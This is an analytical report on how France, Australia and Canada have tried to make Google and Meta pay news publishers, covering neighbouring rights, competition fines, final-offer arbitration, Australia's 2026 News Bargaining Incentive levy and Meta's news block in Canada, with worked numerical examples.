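A right to charge helps a seller only if the buyer would rather pay than go without. Suppose that, compared with a bare headline, a snippet brings a newspaper extra readers worth 4 a year and improves a search engine's results by an amount worth 1. Under the equal split that Baker and colleagues use, each side should end up with 2.5, so the newspaper would have to pay the search engine 1.5. On these numbers, the newspaper does better by granting a free licence than by bargaining.

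Competition between newspapers weakens their position further. If one refuses to waive payment and the others agree, readers click on the others' snippets, so a newspaper loses more readers by refusing alone than it would if all refused together. Spain's ban on waivers solved this problem because no publisher could undercut the rest, but Google could still close its news service there.

The French order took away the option of showing nothing and paying nothing, which had decided the outcome in Germany. Google had to keep showing the extracts even if the talks failed, so the newspaper got its 4 and the search engine its 1 either way, and only the payment remained to be settled. If Google expected a fine of 2 for stalling, any payment below 2 would cost it less than stalling.

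In this example the search engine could end up paying more for the snippet than it is worth to it, and it is fair to object that the authority was then making Google buy something it would rather do without. The objection is weaker for the press as a whole than for a single newspaper. Google can drop any one title without most users noticing, but a search engine with no French news would be considerably worse. Valuing each newspaper separately, at 1 each, therefore understates what Google gets from all of them together. An order that covers every publisher comes closer to setting a price for that combined value.

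The step also depended on a judgement that the German office had declined to make when it looked at much the same conduct and accepted Google's reasons. The French authority could point to a newer law whose stated purpose was to get publishers paid, and it treated Google's zero price as a way round that law.

### Two fines and a set of commitments

The order did not produce a settled price for some time. Google signed a framework agreement with the main newspaper alliance, Apig, in January 2021, but in July the Autorité de la concurrence fined it €500 million for disregarding several of its orders (*Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies*, 2021). The authority found that Google had steered the talks towards News Showcase and treated the neighbouring right as an accessory with no separate value. Google then had two months to make the complainants a proper offer and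 supply the data behind it, or pay daily fines, according to the Council of Europe's European Audiovisual Observatory.

In June 2022 the authority accepted commitments from Google and made them binding. Google undertook to negotiate on transparent and objective criteria and to make an offer within three months. If the parties still disagreed, the publisher could go to arbitration. An independent trustee would monitor compliance. The 2019 law had provided no such third party. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, delegation had gone from low to high, while the right itself had barely changed.

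Google broke some of these commitments within two years. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* (2024) announced a €250 million fine in the authority's fourth decision on the case in four years. Part of the decision concerned Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. Google had used press articles for Bard without telling publishers or the authority. The authority also found that Google gave publishers no technical way to refuse that use without losing display on its other services, which weakened them in any negotiation over price. Google agreed not to contest the facts and proposed corrective measures.

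The authority that fined Google considered only whether the company had kept its commitments. It expressly left open whether AI use of press articles infringes the neighbouring right, as the legal journal MediaLaws points out. Google's commitments on how to negotiate turned out to cover a product that hardly anyone had in mind when the company made them. Publishers' licences with AI companies are a separate development.

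### How much publishers receive

Google claims to have signed more than 500 agreements in France, covering almost 450 publications and 280 publishers and agencies, according to a report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture* (Laugier, 2026). Google renewed its agreements with the main publishers' groups in 2025. It says its total contribution roughly equals the state's direct aid to the press, but neither Google nor the publishers disclose the sums.

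The only public accounts come from the DVP, a collecting society that represents 55 per cent of the publishing market. In 2025 it collected €21.4 million from platforms for 919 publications, an average of about €23,000 each. French press advertising revenue fell from €3.1 billion in 2012 to €1.6 billion in 2025. The drop in 2025 was 6.4 per cent, or roughly €110 million, and the DVP's receipts offset about a fifth of it. The DVP's figures exclude the separate deals made by large dailies such as *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro*.

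Google paid €750 million in fines, about 13 times what the DVP collected between 2023 and 2025. None of the fine money went to the press, as Laugier reminded the Senate. He has asked the government to consider passing on part of any future fines.

Journalists have a legal claim to an "appropriate and equitable" share of the money, but their unions could not see how much publishers received because the contracts are confidential. Publishers had accused the platforms of withholding the same kind of data. Where talks broke down, a public commission set the share at 18 per cent for the newspaper group Ebra and 25 per cent for the regional daily *Sud Ouest*. The main journalists' union complains that many professional journalists have received none of the money they are owed.

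### Meta, and a law for platforms that refuse

Meta signed an agreement with Apig in December 2021, a few months after Google's first fine and without any order against it. It signed another with the DVP in June 2024. Both agreements covered the use of publishers' material only up to the turn of 2025. By then Meta had closed Facebook News, the section of the app for which it had wanted that material. Press reports cited by Laugier put its new offer at about €4 million, down from about €20 million. The parties did not agree, and the members of both groups have received nothing from Meta since, although their articles still circulate on its services.

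Meta's voluntary deal with publishers had lasted as long as Meta needed their content. In July 2026 the French competition authority imposed on Meta much the same orders as it had once imposed on Google (Autorité de la concurrence, *Related rights*, 2026). Meta must resume talks in good faith, covering the period since the start of 2025, and supply the missing data within 15 days. It may not change how it displays the complainants' content while the talks last. Meta appealed in August, and the Paris court of appeal upheld the measures in full, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

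Competition law works slowly and reaches only some platforms. The authority first has to find that a firm is probably dominant, which it did for Meta in personal social networks but could hardly do for a smaller platform. X and LinkedIn have also refused to negotiate, and publishers have had to pursue them in the ordinary courts. In early 2026 a court ordered X to pay AFP €170,000 and set a penalty of €30,000 a day if it failed to give data to the publishers of *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro*. Erwan Balanant, the deputy who proposed a new law, said during the debates that the platforms had time and money and the publishers did not.

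Italy avoided some of this delay. When it adopted the EU right in 2021, it let its communications regulator, AGCOM, set the payment if a platform and a publisher had not agreed within a month. Meta challenged the scheme, but the Court of Justice upheld it on 12 May 2026, including AGCOM's powers to demand data, impose fines and set the payment. The judgment still treats payment as what publishers can claim in return for authorising platforms to use their work, according to Apig's *Droits voisins* (2026).

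The French parliament passed a similar law on 19 November 2026, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 November (Satellifacts, *PPL Droits voisins*, 2026). The law gives the task to Arcom, the broadcasting and digital regulator, which can set the payment itself (Boero, *Droits voisins*, 2026). Arcom can also fine a platform up to 1 per cent of worldwide turnover for withholding data, and platforms may not make publications less visible during negotiations (Blick, *La France adopte une loi pour que Google et Meta paient*, 2026). The French government notified the European Commission of the bill while parliament was still considering it (European Audiovisual Observatory), and so avoided the mistake that caused the German right to fail.

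The procedure is easiest to follow in the text that the Senate adopted in June, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à renforcer l'effectivité des droits voisins* (2026):

1. A publisher asks for data, and the platform has 30 days to supply it.
2. If the two have not agreed on a price within three months of a request to negotiate, either can go to Arcom.
3. Arcom has two months to decide which side's proposal complies with the law. It sets its own figure only if neither does, or if nobody has made a proposal.
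4. The loser can appeal, but normally has to pay in the meantime.

This resembles final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. If a fair payment is 10, a platform that proposes 1 against a publisher's 12 will probably have to pay 12, so both sides have a reason to move towards 10 before Arcom sees their figures. Arcom's power to substitute its own number weakens that incentive a little, because a side that makes an absurd proposal may escape the consequences if the other side's proposal is also unlawful. Australia threatened platforms with the same kind of arbitration.

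The new law caps fines at a tenth of what competition law allows, but Arcom does not have to show that a platform is dominant before it acts. The law's effect will depend largely on whether Arcom gets the staff to enforce it, which Apig's president, Marc Feuillée, expects the 2027 budget to decide.

After Google introduced AI summaries in its French search results, Apig, which represents nearly 300 titles, complained to the competition authority in August 2026 that Google was using content without prior permission or separate payment. Google answered that it had changed how it pays the press, according to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026). A summary that answers the reader's question makes a click less likely, so a snippet may no longer be worth the 4 it gave the newspaper in the example above. A publisher that gets little traffic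 from Google loses less by refusing. The neighbouring right is also before the EU court again. In November 2026 the French culture ministry sent the judges a note defending the payments that publishers receive from Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Rees's *La France au secours des éditeurs de presse devant la justice européenne* (2026).

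## How did Australia turn offers of help into contracts, and why did it need a second law?

France made Google negotiate by treating its refusal to pay as a probable abuse of a dominant position. Australia's parliament acted without waiting for an abuse, passing a law in February 2021 that let a minister send platforms to arbitration over the price of news. Google and Facebook signed about three dozen agreements with publishers, although no minister ever used the power. But the agreements had end dates, and a platform that stopped showing news would have had nothing to arbitrate. Meta, Facebook's parent company, dropped its deals in 2024. The government responded with a charge on advertising revenue, in force since August 2026. A platform owes the charge whether or not it shows news, and can reduce it by paying publishers.

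### From a voluntary code to a compulsory one

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, reported in 2019 that large platforms had much more bargaining power than news businesses. At the end of that year the government asked platforms and publishers to agree on voluntary codes of conduct with the ACCC's help. Such a code might have improved how platforms shared data or ranked stories, but a platform could have refused to include payment.

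The talks on payment made little progress. In April 2020, as the pandemic reduced newspapers' advertising, the government gave up on the voluntary approach and told the ACCC to draft a mandatory code. In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia if parliament passed the bill as it stood. Microsoft offered Bing as a replacement, which weakened the threat.

### How the 2021 code was meant to work

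The News Media Bargaining Code is a bargaining code, a law that makes large platforms negotiate payment with news businesses under threat of arbitration. It has four stages:

1. The Treasurer designates a platform, which means naming the company and the services that the code will cover. Without a designation, a platform has no duties under the code.
2. A registered news business tells the platform that it wants to bargain, and both must then negotiate in good faith.
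3. If they have not agreed on payment after three months, they go to mediation. A mediator helps them look for a settlement but cannot impose one.
4. If mediation fails, a panel sets the payment by final-offer arbitration, in which it must normally pick one side's figure. The result binds both sides.

Ordinary arbitration can reward exaggeration. If a panel tends to split the difference, a publisher that wants 10 has reason to ask for 20, as does the platform to offer nothing. Final-offer arbitration discourages this, but not enough to make both sides name the fair figure.

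Suppose that a panel will judge the fair yearly payment to be somewhere between A$6 million and A$14 million, with every value in that range equally likely, and will pick whichever offer is closer to its judgement. The platform offers A$6 million. The publisher's prospects depend on what it asks for:

| Publisher asks for | It wins if the panel's fair figure is above | Chance of winning | Average payment |
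|---|---|---|---|
| A$10 million | A$8 million | 75% | A$9 million |
| A$14 million | A$10 million | 50% | A$10 million |
| A$18 million | A$12 million | 25% | A$9 million |
| A$22 million | A$14 million | 0% | A$6 million |

The publisher does best by asking for A$14 million. If the panel had averaged the two offers, asking for A$22 million would have brought in A$14 million instead of A$6 million.

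The platform is under the same pressure. If the publisher demands A$14 million and the platform offers A$6 million, the platform pays A$10 million on average. If it offers only A$2 million, the panel will pick the publisher's figure three times out of four, and the average rises to A$11 million. So neither side gains by moving away from A$14 million and A$6 million. A small publisher that could not survive on A$6 million would ask for less than A$14 million to improve its odds. Both sides can also see that the average is A$10 million, and can save legal fees by settling near it.

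The example assumes that the two sides have roughly the same idea of what a panel would consider fair. A platform knows much better than a publisher how much it earns from news, and the French cases show how slowly platforms hand over such data. No dispute has reached an Australian panel, so its ability to handle this problem is untested.

### A news ban and the amendments that ended it

Google agreed terms with the broadcaster and publisher Seven West Media on 15 February 2021, as the vote approached. Two days later, newspapers owned by Nine Entertainment reported that Google would pay Nine more than A$30 million a year. Reuters' *Australia says content laws already working after Nine-Google deal reports* (2021) reports that the government said its promised laws were already working. Nine's money came through News Showcase, a product Google was already offering in Europe. The Market Online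 noted at the time that the government might hold off on designating Google.

Facebook instead blocked news in Australia on 18 February, and its filter also removed the pages of health departments, charities and emergency services. Facebook argued that news made up less than 4 per cent of what its users saw, and that publishers chose to post it. After several days of talks, the government agreed to amend the bill and Facebook agreed to restore news. Parliament passed the law on 25 February.

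The most important amendment required the Treasurer to consider, before designating a platform, whether it had already made a significant contribution to the Australian news industry through commercial deals. The amendments also gave platforms a month's notice before designation and put mediation ahead of arbitration.

These changes turned the code into a threat that a platform could avoid by paying publishers. They also let the platform choose whom to pay, since the Treasurer would consider its contribution to the industry as a whole. A publisher that no platform approached could not start arbitration, because the Treasurer first had to designate a platform. Neither the government that passed the law nor the Labor government that followed ever designated one.

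The code could never make a platform pay more than news was worth to it, because the platform could drop news instead. Suppose that news earns a social network A$30 million a year, and that arbitration with every registered publisher would cost it A$100 million. If the Treasurer designates the network, it loses less by dropping news than by keeping it. It will therefore pay up to A$30 million for deals that avoid designation, even if an arbitrator would award the publishers more. If news is later worth only A$5 million to the network, it will pay at most that. A search engine that faced the same arbitration cost but would lose A$200 million without news would keep it and pay up to A$100 million.

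### Who got the money

The code is thought to have produced about 36 agreements, one of which covered 24 smaller publishers, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), which follows media policy through its Centre for Media Transition. The Nightly's *News media bargaining code* estimates that the deals with Google and Meta together brought in about A$200 million a year. The Nightly belongs to Seven West Media, which received some of that money. The men's lifestyle site Man of Many, a critic with the opposite interest, gives a similar peak of A$200 million to A$250 million in *Australia Just Legislated for its Most Concentrated Media Market. Again* (2026), and adds that three commercial publishers received the substantial majority.

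An even split of A$200 million would have given each agreement about A$5.6 million, but Nine's deal with Google alone was worth more than five times that. Some publishers got nothing. The Daily Aus, a news outlet aimed at young Australians, says in *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* that many publishers made deals but it did not.

The contracts legally required payment, but Man of Many complains that they did not oblige publishers to spend the money on reporting. It counts about 450 redundancies among Australian journalists in 2024, overwhelmingly at the companies that had received the most. Nine cut 200 jobs, and Seven West Media announced up to 150. Because these cuts followed Meta's exit, they do not show that the payments failed while they lasted, but they suggest that publishers had used the money to run their newsrooms much as before and had little left over when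 one payer stopped.

### Why Meta could leave

In early 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, and in April it closed Facebook News there too. Meta later said that the product's daily users had already fallen by more than 80 per cent, according to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue*. That figure is weak evidence about news in the main feed, where most people would come across it. But the decline fits the pattern of Meta's French agreements, which also ended once Meta no longer wanted the material for Facebook News.

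The publishers had no contractual right to a renewal. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could then have removed news from its service, as it had done for several days in 2021 and was still doing in Canada. An arbitrator would then have had nothing to price. The Australian Government has since called this a "loophole". Sarah Henderson, an opposition senator, called Meta's exit a "dirty trick", though Meta had only let its contracts expire.

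Google's 2021 deals with Nine and Seven West Media were also due to start expiring in April 2026, and officials told media executives that they wanted a new policy in place by then, according to Capital Brief's *Labor aims for news incentive solution before big Google deals expire* (2025). If Google had concluded from Meta's example that it would not be designated either, publishers would again have depended on its goodwill. In April 2026 the heads of the public broadcaster ABC, News Corp Australasia, Nine and other media companies urged parliament to act. In their *Joint Statement* (Marks, Kendall and colleagues, 2026), they praised Google as positive about doing deals and said that the others needed to negotiate.

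### A charge that contracts can reduce

The government announced the News Bargaining Incentive on 12 December 2024 and published draft legislation in April 2026. Parliament passed the law on 20 August, and it took effect a week later. The incentive is a levy that a company can reduce by signing qualifying contracts, and it leaves the 2021 code in place.

A company owes the charge only if it meets two conditions, according to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), the accounting firm's briefing for its tax clients. Its corporate group must run a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia, or a search service with more than 10 million. The group must also earn more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising in Australia on those services. The charge is 2.75 per cent of that revenue from two years earlier, so the 2026–27 charge depends on revenue in 2024–25.

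The design changed a good deal in four months:

| | Draft of April 2026 | Law of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate and base | 2.25% of all Australian revenue | 2.75% of Australian digital advertising revenue |
| Professional networks such as LinkedIn | Excluded | Covered if large enough |
| Minimum number of deals | 4 | 8 |
| Largest share of the charge that deals with one news group can remove | 25% | 25% |
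| Credit for each A$1 paid to a large publisher | A$1.50 | A$1.50 |
| Credit for each A$1 paid to a small or medium publisher | A$1.70 | A$2.00 |

When the government narrowed the base, it raised the rate to keep the total about the same. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, said in an interview (Treasury Ministers, 2026) that advertising was the part of the business that used the news. An amendment on the day of the final vote raised the rate again, from 2.5 to 2.75 per cent, so several press reports from that day give the wrong figure.

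A publisher counts as small or medium if its turnover is below roughly A$50 million. The government proposed the higher credit because smaller publishers have less bargaining power and are less likely to get a deal, according to its explanation of the draft, as described in PPC Land's *Australia's news tax on Google and Meta*.

### The arithmetic

A platform with A$4 billion of Australian advertising revenue would owe A$110 million at 2.75 per cent. Each dollar it paid to a large publisher would remove A$1.50 of the charge, so A$73.3 million in such deals would remove all of it. If it dealt only with small and medium publishers, A$55 million would be enough. It would save A$36.7 million in the first case and A$55 million in the second, and would also get whatever the contracts provide, such as the right to show articles.

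| What the platform does | Paid to publishers under contracts | Paid as the charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs nothing | 0 | A$110 million | A$110 million |
| Spends A$60 million with large publishers | A$60 million | A$20 million | A$80 million |
| Clears the charge with large publishers | A$73.3 million | 0 | A$73.3 million |
| Clears the charge with small publishers | A$55 million | 0 | A$55 million |

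The second row assumes at least eight deals, because a platform with fewer gets no credit. A platform can earn credit for at most a quarter of the charge from any one news group, or A$27.5 million here. It reaches that cap by paying a large group A$18.3 million or a small one A$13.75 million. It can carry unused credit forward but cannot claim a refund.

Tax rules make signing deals even cheaper relative to paying the charge. According to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), companies cannot deduct the charge from their taxable income. They can usually deduct what they pay under a commercial contract. At the 30 per cent company tax rate, A$73.3 million of deals would cost a platform about A$51 million after tax, less than half the cost of the charge.

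Under the new law, a platform can no longer avoid payment by dropping news, as Meta did. The social network in the earlier example could previously remove news and owe nothing. Under the incentive it owes the charge whether or not it carries news, so removing news would cost it A$5 million a year in lost value and save nothing. A minister no longer has to decide whether to act, because a company that meets the tests must file a return with the tax office. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the 2021 code had strong written terms but bound no one until the Treasurer made a designation. The 2026 charge is a precise obligation from the start, and tax officials and courts can enforce it.

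The new law is much looser about the contracts themselves. It does not set a price for an article or require a platform to deal with any particular publisher. Transitional rules let a broader range of deals count at first, including some with news businesses that are not on the official register. Advertising or marketing can make up as much as 40 per cent of the value of such a deal, according to KPMG. A platform could get part of its credit for money it might have spent on promotion anyway.

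Any charge a platform pays goes back to the news industry, under a formula that the law firm JWS (2026) explains. The scheme can set aside 10 per cent for grants, split equally between individuals and very small outlets on the one hand and Australian Associated Press (AAP), a news agency that supplies other publishers, on the other. Registered publishers share the rest in proportion to the journalists and editors they employ, with extra weight for regional outlets, smaller businesses and those serving diverse communities. If a platform paid the full A$110 million, A$11 million could go to grants. A publisher with 5 per cent of the approved claims would then receive A$4.95 million of the remaining A$99 million.

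News businesses as a whole therefore receive more when a platform refuses to deal than when it signs enough contracts to reduce its bill to zero. In the example, they get A$110 million if it refuses and between A$55 million and A$73.3 million if it signs those contracts. The government gives up the difference to encourage private contracts. A large publisher may still prefer a contract, because a deal worth A$18.3 million would be hard to match through a formula that counts journalists across the whole country.

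### Does the law favour large publishers?

Man of Many argues that the eight-deal rule is weaker than it seems. Four deals at the 25 per cent cap remove the whole charge, so a platform can pay four large groups A$18.3 million each, sign four more contracts for token sums and comply in full. State of Digital Publishing, a trade website, makes the same calculation.

On 3 August the government had announced a stricter cap of about 17 per cent, which would have spread the money across at least six groups. Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the businesses that employed the most journalists, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). The government needed the opposition's votes, and within ten days the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, had agreed to restore the 25 per cent cap and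 raise the minimum from six deals to eight. Mediaweek's *Labor retreats on tech levy after media backlash* presents the result as a win for publishers.

Smaller companies had asked for more. In its *News Bargaining Incentive Draft Legislation Recommendations* (2026), Conexus Financial, a specialist publisher, wanted at least a quarter of a platform's credit to come from deals with small and medium publishers, and a credit of at least A$2.50 for each dollar paid to them. The law sets that credit at A$2 and doesn't guarantee them a share.

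The higher credit could still direct some money to small publishers. A deal worth A$500,000 with a small publisher earns A$1 million of credit. A platform would have to pay a large publisher about A$667,000 for the same credit, so the small deal is cheaper unless the extra negotiation costs more than A$167,000. But a platform would need 110 of these A$500,000 deals to spend A$55 million, and might prefer to pay A$18.3 million more for four big contracts. One agreement with an association of small publishers could reduce the cost of negotiating, as the deal with 24 publishers presumably did under the old code.

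Small publishers are protected mainly by the scheme that distributes the charge, but it will have little to distribute if platforms sign enough contracts. Man of Many calls this a fund "designed to stay empty". According to UTS, Mulino replied that a platform might sign some deals and pay the rest of its bill as a charge. A platform could do that, but it would pay more than if it signed further contracts, because each extra dollar spent on contracts reduces the charge by at least A$1.50. The fund will fill only if platforms find further contracts too troublesome or refuse on principle to sign any.

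Large publishers can also benefit twice. UTS objects that companies with their own platform deals may also claim from the fund, directly after AAP has taken its share. Man of Many has an interest in these arguments, because the media regulator removed it from the register of eligible news businesses in January 2026 and it would gain from broader rules. Its arithmetic is still correct, and UTS, which has no such interest, largely agrees about whom the bargaining part of the law is likely to help.

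### AI companies stay outside

The charge does not apply to a search service that relies solely or mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. JWS explains that a conventional search engine is still covered if it only uses such a model to summarise or interpret its results. Google therefore cannot avoid the charge by putting an AI summary above its links. KPMG gives a stand-alone chatbot that answers without searching the internet as an example of a service outside the law.

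This leaves out AI services, which may soon matter a great deal to publishers. As with AI summaries in search results, a reader who gets an answer from one is less likely to visit the newspaper's site. Edward Hurcombe, a media researcher quoted in RMIT's *News Bargaining Incentive overhaul delivers wins for smaller publishers*, thinks the changes do not go far enough in dealing with AI. The government says it will handle AI in a separate regulatory response, and UTS objects that the government is asking publishers to take this promise on trust.

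The exclusion could also reopen a version of the old loophole. The charge covers only advertising on services within its scope. If Google's users moved from its search page to its chatbot, Gemini, and advertisers followed them, Google would owe less even though it had kept its users and still used news. The tax commissioner can cancel the benefit of a scheme whose main purpose or effect is to reduce the charge, but a genuine change in how people look things up would probably not count as a scheme.

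### The trade dispute

Meta (2026) called the draft "a retroactive tax on a handful of foreign companies". It also cited a 2023 study by the consultancy NERA, which found that publishers benefited considerably from being on Facebook. Both claims have some merit. Publishers do gain readers from platforms, as the closure of Google News in Spain showed, and the law applies to a financial year that had ended before parliament passed it. But Meta was commenting on a draft that still used all Australian revenue as its base, and the final law addresses that part of its complaint.

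The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade body for technology companies, has made the most detailed legal case against the law, in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). The trade agreement between Australia and the United States forbids either country to make an advantage conditional on a company's meeting domestic content requirements. CCIA argues that the law does this by lowering a company's bill if it pays Australian news businesses. It also argues that the law treats American suppliers worse than similar Australian ones, and has urged the US government to prepare trade measures. Meta had warned in June that the draft could draw such a response, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*.

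The thresholds do not mention nationality, but the government expects the law to reach Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, and only TikTok has a parent company outside the United States. CCIA is also right that the charge does not depend directly on whether a platform benefits from news, since it applies even to a platform that carries none. That undermines Mulino's argument that the charge targets the part of the business that uses news. But the government could hardly have kept that connection without keeping the loophole, because a platform can avoid any payment that depends on showing news by no longer showing it. Australia replaced a price for content with something closer to a tax, which is harder to avoid but easier to challenge under a trade agreement.

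### What platforms have done since August

Country Press Australia, which represents local and regional newspapers, welcomed the law and said it already had a valued relationship with Google, according to GXpress' *CPA ‘ready to work’ with big tech after NBI passage* (2026). As of early December 2026, no new contract, payment of the charge or withdrawal of news appears to be public.

Part of the reason may be timing. The first charge covers the financial year 2025–26. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to file their returns, and they pay within 21 days of receiving the tax office's assessment. A deal counts only if the parties finalise it before the end of the platform's own reporting year. For Google and Meta, whose accounts follow the calendar year, the relevant reporting year ended eight months before the law passed, so it appears that only deals already in place can reduce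 their first bills. Google could count its 2021 contracts, but Meta had ended its own and may have nothing to set against the charge.

For the 2026–27 charge, the same companies must finish their deals by 31 December 2026. Meta will have to choose between signing at least eight contracts and paying the full charge for a second year, unless it expects American trade pressure to change the law first.

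## Why did bargaining laws elsewhere sometimes end in withdrawal or a fund?

Platforms cannot avoid Australia's 2026 charge by dropping news. Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 let platforms avoid payment this way, and Meta dropped news there. Google kept news in return for an exemption that costs it about C$100 million a year. In 2024, California abandoned a similar bill in favor of a fund that the state and Google would finance. Competition authorities in South Africa and the United Kingdom have tried to get publishers better terms from Google without a bargaining law.

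### Canada's law applied automatically

Under the 2021 Australian code, a platform had no duties until the Treasurer named it. Canada's *Online News Act* (Government of Canada, 2023) applies without such a decision to any search engine or social network whose operator has much more bargaining power than news businesses. The operator must report itself to the CRTC, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. The *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2024) set the threshold at global revenue above C$1 billion and at least 20 million monthly users in Canada. When the government published draft rules in September 2023, only Google and Facebook met the threshold, and Microsoft's Bing was the next closest, according to the business newspaper OBJ.

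A covered platform has to bargain with eligible news businesses, and final-offer arbitration follows if talks and mediation fail. The CRTC must exempt a platform from these requirements for up to five years if it has already signed agreements that, taken together, provide fair payment, support news production and include local, Indigenous and minority-language outlets.

Under the Act, a platform makes news available if it reproduces any part of an article or helps people reach it "by any means, including an index, aggregation or ranking". Google's German tactic of showing only a link and a headline would therefore not have helped it in Canada. But a service that carries no news falls outside the Act and owes nothing, so platforms had to either pay or remove every news link.

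### Google stayed for a fixed price

A week after the Act passed, Google announced that it would remove links to Canadian news once the law took effect. Meta started its block on 1 August 2023 and completed it by 9 August, before the rules on exemptions existed. The block covered foreign as well as Canadian outlets.

The draft of those rules contained a formula for each platform's contribution, and OBJ's headline put the total for Google and Meta at C$230 million a year. Google objected that the formula set a minimum but no maximum, which left its liability unlimited. Several publishers sided with Google on this point because they expected to suffer if it withdrew. The final regulations of December 2023 dropped the formula. Under a special rule, the largest search engine can meet the Act's test of supporting the news market by contributing C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. In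 the Canada Gazette, the government gave Google's "continued participation" as one purpose of the rule.

Google also won two smaller concessions. Platforms got 180 days instead of 30 to report themselves, which gave them time to sign deals before arbitration could begin. The regulations also state that agreements need not include payment for merely linking to news, in response to Google's complaint about a "link tax".

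More than 600 news businesses with 1,435 outlets answered Google's call for claimants in early 2024. Google then signed a single agreement with the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes the money, and the CRTC (2024) approved a five-year exemption on 28 October. The collective divides the money by the number of employees who produce original online news. Small publishers wanted freelancers to count too, but the CRTC refused. The public broadcaster CBC can receive at most 7 per cent and other broadcasters 30 per cent, and the collective may keep 2 per cent for its costs. That leaves at least C$61 million of each C$100 million for newspapers and online outlets.

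Recipients must commit to spending most of the money on producing news, a condition that Man of Many found missing from the Australian contracts. The CRTC can repeal the exemption if Google breaks its terms, which would expose Google to the arbitration it is paying to avoid.

### What the block did to publishers

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, was already collecting Facebook data when the block began (*Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch*, 2025). *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to compare activity before and after the block, from June to December 2023. The sample included the pages of 794 local and 60 national outlets. Reactions, comments and shares fell by about 85 per cent for local outlets and 64 per cent for national ones, some of which have readers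 abroad who could still see the posts. Almost half of the local outlets had stopped posting by the end of September.

The comparison has no control group, such as similar outlets in another country, so part of the drop could reflect a decline that was already under way. Facebook's referrals to popular Canadian news sites had fallen by about 74 per cent since 2020, according to Similarweb figures in the Reuters article *Meta's Canada news ban fails to dent Facebook usage* (Paul and Scherer, 2023). But a decline over three years cannot explain most of a drop that took a few weeks and began when Meta hid the posts from the outlets' main audience.

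A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared the same weeks of May and June in 2023 and 2024, which removes seasonal effects. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 no longer posted anywhere. Engagement with Canadian outlets across five platforms fell 43 per cent. It rose 24 per cent on TikTok but fell 22 per cent on YouTube, so other platforms made up little of what outlets had lost on Facebook and Instagram.

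*Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, fairly objects that the report has no data on visits to news sites and apps. Likes and comments don't measure visits, and an outlet that stops posting on social media may still be publishing. The Observatory's figures therefore don't show how many readers Canadian publishers lost, whereas the economists who studied the closure of Google News in Spain measured visits directly.

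The group's later data cover nearly 9 million posts by 856 news organisations between 2023 and 2025. *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (Media Ecosystem Observatory, 2026) reports that these organisations also cut their posts on X by 55 per cent, although X had not blocked them. Some of the retreat from social media would probably have happened without Meta's block. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that local outlets are disappearing from social media, particularly in smaller communities.

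### What it did to Meta

Meta appears to have lost almost nothing. Similarweb found that daily Facebook users in Canada and the time they spent on the app stayed roughly the same in August 2023, and Data.ai, another analytics firm, also saw no meaningful change. Those figures cover only the first month, but in July 2024, 86 per cent of Canadians in the Observatory's survey still used Facebook or Instagram at least monthly.

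Activity in Facebook groups supports the same conclusion. Parker and colleagues followed 589 political and community groups whose members had often shared news links, and found no change in the number of posts or reactions after the block. Members of the political groups got round the block by posting screenshots of articles, which were fewer than the earlier links but drew about as much engagement in total. Meta thus kept some of the benefit of news without paying for it. Unreliable sites did not fill the gap, at least through links. The share of links in the political groups that went to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8 per cent before the block to 1.4 per cent afterwards.

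Many users did not notice the block on news, so they had no reason to leave the platforms over it. In 2024 only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the block, and 70 per cent of Facebook's users still said they got news there. By 2026, 41 per cent of Facebook users and 26 per cent of Instagram users knew that news outlets could not publish on those services.

### What news is worth to each company

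Google and Meta differ first in how people use them. Someone searching for an election result may try another search engine if the result is missing, while someone scrolling through Facebook just sees a different post. Meta said that links to news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Its reports for the United States also showed that 18 of the 20 most-viewed links in early 2023 were news stories. Both can be true because most posts contain no link.

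Payments in Australia give a rough idea of how much news is worth to Google relative to Meta. Rod Sims led the competition regulator when it designed the 2021 code. His *Making tech giants pay for news was a success* (2026) puts the deals at about A$250 million a year and Google's share at 70 per cent. That would be A$175 million from Google and A$75 million from Meta, before Meta let its contracts lapse. An American white paper of 2023 estimated that Google made $21 billion from linking to news and Meta $4 billion, according to GZERO Media. That gap is much larger, but the platforms might keep some of this revenue without news. A person who finds no article about a new car may still click on an advertisement for one.

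Experiments that remove news come closer to measuring the right quantity. Google ran one in Europe for about two and a half months, hiding EU press publishers' content from 1 per cent of its users in eight countries. In March 2025 it reported that use of its search engine had fallen by 0.8 per cent and that its advertising revenue had not measurably changed. It concluded that the lost searches had earned little or nothing.

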